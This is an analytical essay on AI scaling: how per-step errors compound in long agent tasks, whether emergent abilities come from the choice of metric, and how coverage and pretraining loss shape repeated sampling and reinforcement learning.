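The average risk of failure per step can decline even if the risk is constant within each task and agents don't become more careful as they go. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time in half the tasks in a test, and 95 per cent of the time in the other half. At 70 steps it finishes 48 per cent of the tasks. If every task had the same constant error rate, a 48 per cent success rate at 70 steps would fall to less than 0.1 per cent at 700, but this agent still finishes 25 per cent, nearly all of them easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper, and it could explain part of the decline.

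In tests where every step is equally hard, agents tend to get worse as they go. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four synthetic tasks. Of three curve shapes, pⁿ fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, though some of this decline presumably came after a first mistake. In a task that required following a hidden chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 per cent of the time with 8 links. Given that result, pⁿ predicts 76 per cent with 16 links, but the model managed only 13 per cent.

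Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 office and programming tasks. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success was 76 per cent in the shortest group, then 60, 51 and 52 per cent in the longer ones. The paper concludes that success falls faster than pⁿ, but its data are mixed. If tasks in the third group have about four times as many steps as those in the first, as the paper assumes, pⁿ predicts that Qwen3 30B's success would fall from 76 per cent in the first group to 33 in the third. It fell to 22. For DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models tested, pⁿ predicts a fall from 93 per cent to 74, but it scored 85.

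Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep declines to correlated errors, because an agent that goes wrong tends to keep going wrong. But for a given average accuracy per step, such correlation raises the chance of a flawless run, because more of the mistakes fall in runs that have already failed. A model that gets every step right in 99 per cent of its runs and every step wrong in the rest would finish tasks of any length 99 per cent of the time. Harder steps in the longer tasks seem a more likely cause. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first part in 1 per cent of the shortest tasks and 25 per cent of the longest.

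How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps it takes an agent. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks that take a person the same time. With partial credit, average scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest groups, while scores on programming tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

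A single hard step can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a task has 99 routine steps and one hard step that the model gets right half the time. Raising accuracy on each routine step from 99 to 99.5 per cent lifts the chance of finishing the task from 18 to 30 per cent, but even perfect accuracy on those steps would lift it only to 50. If the model can't do the hard step, improving on the routine ones doesn't help it finish the task.

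### Catching mistakes in time

The horizon formula treats every mistake as final, but a programmer who introduces a bug can usually find it and fix it. If an agent repairs a share c of its mistakes in time, only the rest count, and the horizon becomes roughly

$$H_{0.5} \approx \frac{0.693}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes lengthens its horizon from 69 steps to about 690. Raising the accuracy to 99.9 per cent without any repairs has the same effect.

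Small models repair far fewer than nine in ten of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge the errors of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of tool use. Qwen3-8B recovered from 19 per cent of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14 per cent of the runs that had any. By the formula above, a repair rate of 19 per cent would lengthen a 69-step horizon to only 85 steps.

The information needed to repair a mistake is often available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault typically entered 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. In the paper's opening example, an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some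 code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents repair mistakes in successful ones.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely got out. This looks more like an occasional collapse than the smooth decline of pⁿ.

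Models seem to be getting better at recovering from errors. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growth of its measured horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery. The system around a model can also help. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models make fewer errors per step but don't stop errors from compounding. It gets steadier results by splitting a task into isolated steps and checking a few steps ahead.

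In some long tasks, a mistake only wastes time. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied two benchmarks on which agents spend hours on problems such as speeding up code or proving theorems. The benchmarks record the best verified score so far, so a failed attempt can't lower the result. Average scores across ten categories of task were still rising in the last stretch of the runs, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83 per cent in the first interval to 48 per cent in the last. In these tasks, a lower error rate per step helps only if it also makes an agent more likely to find further improvements.

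## Are sudden jumps in ability real or produced by the metric?

Some of the sudden jumps that researchers have reported in large models may just be small gains per step that add up to a steep rise in a score. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name still used for these jumps. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above chance.

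"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an example from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. The task is to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the 13-billion-parameter model. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

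Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or the next-token objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without either change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but not at 62 billion and 3 × 10²³. If both versions were trained on about 780 billion tokens, as those figures imply, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that their losses differ by only about 0.045 nats, or 2 per cent.

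When an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM performed above chance with fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

The researchers also measured the loss on the answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. In three of these tasks, the model writes an answer. Models with up to 27 billion parameters got nearly all of these answers wrong, but their loss on the right answers fell as model size increased, so the small models were improving even though their scores barely changed. However, the researchers couldn't predict from the loss where the score would jump, and the loss curves also bent visibly at that scale.

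In the other three tasks, the model chooses among options. The falling loss is harder to interpret there because the average loss on the wrong options fell too. The paper attributes this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose one model gives a probability of 99 per cent to one of two options, picked at random, and another gives 50 per cent to each. The first has an average loss of 2.31 nats on the right answer and the second has 0.69, although neither is better than chance at identifying it.

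### How a smooth loss can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researchers' choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. (Schaeffer also led the 2024 study of how wrong options disturb multiple-choice scores.) Their argument starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, where c and a are constants:

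$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-a}$$

The chance of getting one token right is e to the power −ℓ, which rises smoothly as the model grows. Under exact match, the chances for the n tokens of the answer multiply, like those for the steps of a long task:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx e^{-n\,\ell(N)}$$

A metric that counts wrong tokens is instead about n(1 − e^−ℓ), which changes gradually. The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer, using a made-up loss that falls to a third of its value with each tenfold increase in model size.

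| Parameters | Loss per answer token (nats) | Chance that a token is right | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.70 | 7% | 0.0001% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.90 | 41% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.30 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 0.2 |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would score about zero and one, and the next would score about 22, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues identify two other things that make the jump look sharper. A short test can't distinguish very low accuracy from zero, and a model family with few large models leaves a gap in the graph where the score is rising.

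However, the metric can't explain how steep the rise is. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the exact-match curve has the same shape for any answer length, and going from five tokens to ten only shifts it to models 4.3 times larger. The curve's steepness depends on a, which sets how fast the loss on the answers falls.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. By the formula, going from 1 to 80 per cent means cutting the loss on the whole answer from 4.6 nats to 0.22. If that loss had fallen only as fast as the model-size penalty in the refitted Chinchilla law, the rise would have required a model about 6,000 times larger. The actual model was 29 times larger. This comparison is rough, because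 the formula assumes that a model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, and a model that always picks the most likely token can improve faster. Still, it suggests that GPT-3 got better at addition much faster than at predicting text in general, whichever metric is used.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly.

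Berti and colleagues doubt that this distance measures arithmetic ability. If the right sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, it is one token away from the answer but wrong by 7,000. Also, the largest of the four models has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so no metric can show whether the improvement between those two was smooth.

The second test is more convincing because it keeps the strict metric, exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. The small models' true accuracy had never been zero, but the original tests had too few questions to show it. Berti and colleagues object that the new graphs use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 looks modest.

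Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-bench as a whole. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score, which divides the total range of the results by the typical change from one model size to the next:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump in ability. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

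The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the claimed jumps would appear under widely used metrics even if the choice of metric made no difference. The emergence score can also miss jumps. Berti and colleagues describe four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is 8.5, well below the cutoff of 100 that, according to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues used.

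LaMDA's outputs are public, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could score them with a different metric. On the multiple-choice tasks it examined, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score replaced right-or-wrong grading.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they instead counted the images with error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump out of smooth progress, though not that this explains any particular jump in a language model.

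The paper preserves that difference by stating in its limitations section that language models may well have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in a public comment to Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, saying that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Sampling until the model succeeds

A test with more questions can detect a success rate of one in a thousand, but much lower rates need a different method. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers from the model until one passes. If the first success comes on the 20,000th try, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 20,000. An estimate from a single success is very noisy, but sampling until there are several successes reduces the noise.

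In the worked example above, the model with 100 million parameters would need about 730,000 tries per success and the one with a billion would need about 90. On an ordinary test, both would appear unable to do the task, even though the larger model is about 8,000 times more likely to succeed.

If a question has only one right answer, the logarithm of the pass rate is the loss on that answer with the sign changed, so sampling gives no information beyond the loss. Sampling is more useful for tasks such as programming, where many programs are correct and the loss on one of them doesn't reliably indicate whether the model can solve the task. Sampling doesn't help with multiple-choice questions, since a model that guesses among four options will pass within a few tries.

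*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that small models improve steadily at tasks they appear unable to do, and that their pass rates follow a strict scaling law. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But the paper also reports cases it calls accelerated emergence, in which performance improves faster and faster with scale and the standard scaling formula doesn't fit.

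### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether emergent abilities are real are often asking different questions. They may be asking whether something in the model changes abruptly, whether anyone could predict the change from smaller models, or whether the change matters to the people who use the model. The answers can differ. A change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Gradual improvement can also surprise people if nobody was able to measure it.

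### Whether the underlying change is abrupt

The arithmetic results support gradual change. The best evidence against it is from experiments where a threshold or a split appears even on continuous metrics, which reflect every small improvement.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the results from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

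The curves had two shapes:

| Benchmarks | What happened as loss fell |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande and four Chinese tests of similar kinds | Scores rose from the start |
| MMLU and C-Eval (exam questions), GSM8K in English and in Chinese (school maths) | Scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then rose |

The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to this team's text and tokenizer, so it isn't comparable to the 1.864 nats of the reference step. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, never scored clearly above chance on the last four benchmarks.

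Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before then, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average. The Brier score can therefore halve just because a model becomes less sure of its guesses. This weakens the LaMDA result, because a smooth Brier curve can hide a point at which a model starts to know the answers.

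Du and colleagues describe a threshold rather than a jump, since scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The flat scores above that loss look much like the bottom of an S-shaped curve, although the curve alone wouldn't explain why the probability of the right answer stayed flat too. They also didn't apply a continuous metric to the maths problems, where exact-match scoring could have hidden earlier progress.

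It is also unclear what the models learned at a loss of 2.2. They probably learned more than how to answer with a letter, which is what models learned in the experiments of Bhagia and colleagues. RACE uses nearly the same question format as MMLU but improved from the start, and GSM8K has no options to choose from. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks improved late because they are harder.

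*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of abruptness, found by repeating the same training run many times and changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. One task was to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the answer written backwards and hints marking each digit's position. After training, the team tested whether a model could add 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 small transformers at each size.

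At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score jumped because, at some size, the successful group became the larger one.

Both an average over training runs and a single run at each model size can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose successful runs score 95 per cent and failed ones 2 per cent, and the share of successes rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent over five model sizes. The average score climbs smoothly, from 11 to 30, 49, 67 and 86 per cent, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. But a developer who trains one model of each size might see scores of 2, 2, 95, 95 and 95 per cent, and another developer using different random seeds might see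 the jump one size later.

One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even across the whole set of runs. With network width fixed, no model with one or two layers was highly successful, but a group of highly successful models appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained a single model at each size would probably overestimate the size the task requires.

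The split remained when the team replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer. That metric is continuous, but it depends on a single token and doesn't measure improvement in the others. Their experiment with pretrained models avoids this problem. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained each model on a mixture of news and MMLU-style questions, with 80 seeds per mixture.

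When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25 per cent or above. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored at roughly the chance level or better. The larger model needed fewer questions to reach that level. At the 10 per cent mixture, ordinary loss on the answers also split into groups, and a statistical test put the probability of such a pattern at less than 0.1 per cent if there were only one group. Loss on the training text did not split, so it did not show which models had learned to answer.

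These groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to produce a valid answer, since their scores fell on either side of chance. We can therefore learn little here about reasoning or knowledge. The experiment also used damaged copies of small models, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see whether the results would split into groups. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, all three large models began to score above chance at about the same loss. We wouldn't expect that if models succeeded or failed at random, but three runs are far too few to rule out randomness.

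Berti and colleagues describe further evidence on both sides. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models memorised almost none of them if the model was below a certain size or the biographies were below a certain share of the mixture, even after thousands of repetitions. The loss changed just as sharply. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) compared several thousand public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But the models came from many developers, and if each family has its threshold at a different size, combining them would produce a gradual curve.

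Metric choice explains some of the jumps, including much of the jump in arithmetic, but abrupt changes also happen, at least in small models and on narrow tasks. Berti and colleagues prefer to decide whether a jump is real by looking inside the network for a new mechanism that explains the ability. Hardly anyone has done this for the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

### Whether anyone can predict it

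Smooth progress on a suitable metric should make forecasts possible. In the worked example, the two smallest models have losses of 2.70 and 0.90. If the trend continues, the next model will have a loss of 0.30, which gives 22 per cent on exact match. This could not be predicted from the exact-match scores of the two smallest models, which are roughly zero and 1 per cent. Moderate errors in the forecast are tolerable, since a loss 20 per cent higher than forecast would lower the score from 22 per cent to 17.

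In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He noted that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while other abilities couldn't be predicted even from models with half the compute. He also pointed out that the substitute metric may not be smooth. On a BIG-bench task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, LaMDA's loss on the answers has a large kink at the scale where its ability jumps, and extending the earlier trend would not have predicted it.

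Forecasting has improved since then. Meta's prediction for Llama 3 and the benchmark formula of Krajewski and colleagues both extrapolated to larger models with small errors. The benchmark formula has the same mathematical form as the exact-match curve of Schaeffer and colleagues. Fine-tuning small models on a task can also reveal some abilities early. But forecasters still can't use the benchmark formula to predict when a score will first rise above chance.

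If the threshold that Du and colleagues describe is real, results from before it show no trend to extrapolate, even on a continuous metric. Their theory implies that a lower loss may bring new abilities, but it doesn't specify which ones or where their thresholds lie. Even the reference step's drop of 0.016 nats would be enough for any ability whose threshold fell within that interval, though there might be no such ability. Du and colleagues warn that larger models aren't guaranteed to cross any new thresholds.

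The results of Zhao and colleagues put a different limit on forecasts. Even someone who knew the exact chance of success at every model size could give only a probability that a single expensive training run would succeed.

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that better measurement could have prevented some apparent surprises, and PassUntil extends this to tasks with very low pass rates. Neither shows that all such surprises were avoidable. The critics' strongest cases also rely on hindsight, because the researchers chose the smooth metric after seeing the larger models succeed.

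### Whether it matters in use

A model can still become much more useful when the jump in its score comes entirely from exact-match scoring. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, so an answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is just as wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. The same holds for a password, a dosage or a program that has to run.

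Usefulness can also have a threshold that no test designer put there. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes, and checking a model's attempt takes two. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the task anyway. With a success rate of p, using the model saves 10p − 2 minutes on average:

| Success rate | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|
| 1% | −1.9 |
| 10% | −1.0 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |

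The model saves no time below 20 per cent, so progress from 1 to 20 per cent doesn't help users, but every point after that saves them more time. If checking took eight minutes, the threshold would be 80 per cent. A smooth improvement can therefore make no practical difference for years and then change how people work.

In other uses, partly correct output is still useful. A translator who corrects a draft benefits from every sentence the model gets right, so counting wrong tokens measures the work saved better than exact match does. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind. Neither side has much evidence on this question beyond examples.

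Whether a very low success rate matters also depends on how easy it is to check answers. A model that writes a working program once in 1,000 tries is of little use to someone who takes its first answer, but it can solve the problem for someone who can generate 1,000 programs and test them automatically.

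## What post-training and repeated sampling do with a lower loss

Reinforcement learning after pretraining also improves a model by generating many answers and checking them. For each training problem, a program samples several answers from the model, rewards the right ones, and adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more likely. If every sampled answer is wrong, there is nothing to reward, so the problem gives the model no learning signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens with the problems that most need new ways of reasoning.

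A base model, which has only been pretrained, can therefore become much easier to improve while its own score hardly changes. Suppose its chance of solving each problem in a hard set rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The last row of the table assumes that each training step uses 128 problems with eight answers each, as Yue, Chen and colleagues did for some experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025).

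| Chance of a right answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one attempt per problem | 0.01% | 1% |
| Problems solved within 100 attempts | 1% | 63% |
| Right answers per training step | 0.1 | 10 |

Reinforcement learning would find about one right answer every ten steps with the weaker model and about ten per step with the stronger one.

The second row is an example of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one, so with a perfect checker the score equals pass@N.

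If the loss on a 290-token solution falls as much as the loss on average text, the drop in the reference step would make that solution 100 times more probable. Only solutions that start out improbable can gain this much, since a solution the model already writes half the time can at most double in probability.

### Coverage

How many samples a model needs depends on how much probability it gives to good answers, which researchers call coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with a coverage profile:

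$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole response, π is the distribution that the training text comes from, and π̂ is the model. The profile is the share of real responses whose probability under π is at least N times their probability under π̂, so lower is better. The KL divergence over whole responses is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. The two measures can rank models differently, because an average can be low even if the model does very badly on a few prompts.

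Suppose each problem in a set has one right answer, and the training data always give that answer. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 13.5 per cent on every problem. Model B assigns it a probability of 100 per cent on nine problems in ten, but only one in 3.3 million on the tenth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats per answer) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score with one attempt | 13.5% | 90% |
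| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0% | 10% |
| Score with 100 attempts | nearly 100% | 90% |

Model B has a lower loss and scores far higher with one attempt per problem. But with 100 attempts per problem, Model A solves almost all the problems, and reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reward on every one.

Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N works if and only if the model has a good coverage profile. If a good response is less than N times rarer in the model's output than in the training data, a number of samples proportional to N will usually include one like it. If it is much rarer than that, the samples will usually miss it. The guarantee depends on the training data containing good responses. If only 10 per cent of the data's responses to a task are right, the model needs about ten times as many samples as it would if all were right, and the guaranteed upper limit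 on its failure rate is ten times higher.

### Long answers

The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences on its tokens, so it generally grows with length. Before the reference step, the reducible loss of 0.047 nats per token adds up to 47 nats over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how bad coverage can be at a given divergence:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

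To guarantee that the model covers 90 per cent of responses, the right-hand side has to be 0.1. The number of samples this requires has 205 digits at 47 nats and 136 digits after the step, at 31 nats. The limit is correct but useless here, since models often solve problems with long answers in a few attempts.

Coverage doesn't have to get worse with length. Chen and colleagues explain why using a model that estimates a rare event's probability by counting. If the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the training data contain 1,000 examples, the data will probably include no case of it, so the model will give it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, because the event can happen. But the model still covers all but one response in 10,000, however large N is.

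A model may go badly wrong on a few unfamiliar prompts. The longer the response, the more each of these prompts adds to the divergence, but each counts only once in the coverage profile. Training also limits poor coverage directly. If the model makes a training response N times too rare, its loss on that response is at least ln N higher than the true distribution's, so a model that fits the data well can't have many such responses. From this argument, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the coverage profile that doesn't explicitly depend on response length. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution exactly, and that training finds the setting that best fits the data.

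They also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task for which they knew the true distribution. Across three response lengths, the final divergence grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. In another experiment, the divergence kept falling throughout training, but coverage got worse at some points. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence wasn't the best for repeated sampling.

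Even on the same kind of text, a model with lower loss isn't necessarily better to sample from or train further. Developers can't measure coverage directly, because they don't know the true distribution of text. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints in pairs instead. For each checkpoint, they count the real responses to which another checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. The best checkpoint is the one whose highest count, across all these comparisons, is lowest. They add that nobody yet knows the minimum a base model needs for reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-N.

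### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers have long believed that reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models were scaled up because earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The quote is second-hand. Testing the belief on language models is expensive because it requires repeating both pre-training and reinforcement learning many times.

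Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made the test affordable by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens. They then fine-tuned the models to write out a tree of possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model got every move right and 0 otherwise. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, and fitted this formula to the scores:

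$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives R when C_RL equals a fixed reference amount, C_ref. The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C_RL, and it depends on the model's size N and its number of pretraining tokens T.

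Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that ordering the models by loss perfectly predicts their order by score. Loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores before any. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. The slope of their improvement had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and model size had a weaker effect on it.

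A longer-pretrained model therefore started higher and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. However, a rank correlation only shows how well loss ranks the models, so it can't tell us how much a drop of 0.016 nats improves performance. Shen and colleagues also warn that the slopes describe only the range they tested. On easy puzzles, the pattern broke down as the stronger models approached perfect scores.

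The study gives less support to putting all compute into pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Across model sizes, the fitted formula puts the best share at about 20 per cent for 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for 680 million. With a small budget, most of the compute should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little for a weak model. Once the model is good enough, further pretraining brings smaller gains. If these results hold for frontier models, a developer with ten times more compute should put some of it into reinforcement learning, rather than all of it into lowering the loss as the reference step assumes. But the extrapolation stops at 10²¹ FLOP, where pretraining still gets most of the compute.

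The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts a user can run. When a model had 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped any model except the smallest, and sometimes made results slightly worse. Extra pretraining often raised the 16-attempt score more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

To see whether the pattern extends to text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly about mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Again, checkpoints with a lower loss reached higher scores, and those with more pretraining improved faster. All 14 came from one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of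 tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more pretraining. The ordering also doesn't always hold, since some models that predict text better have turned out worse after post-training, including some that had very long pretraining.

### Fine-tuning a weak model to see what a stronger one will do

If post-training can bring out an ability that a base model barely shows, it might also reveal which abilities larger models will have. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, using checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance, while the larger models rose above it during training.

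They described each benchmark with a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold E, and then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

B is the score before the threshold and A is how fast the score rises after it. Fine-tuning on examples of the task moved the threshold to a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved it further. For a given loss, the shift was the same in models of all three sizes. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on varying numbers of examples D and fitted the thresholds with

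$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where k, α and C are constants. Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, and many were much closer. The team also measured how early it could have predicted successfully by leaving out the best small checkpoints. For MMLU and GSM8K, it needed models with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to succeed. For CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA, it needed about half.

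The allowed error of 0.1 nats is large, though, at six times the drop in the reference step. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats from a run of 10²² FLOP, about the size of the small models' training runs, would take eight times more compute. A prediction could therefore count as a success and still be several times off in compute.

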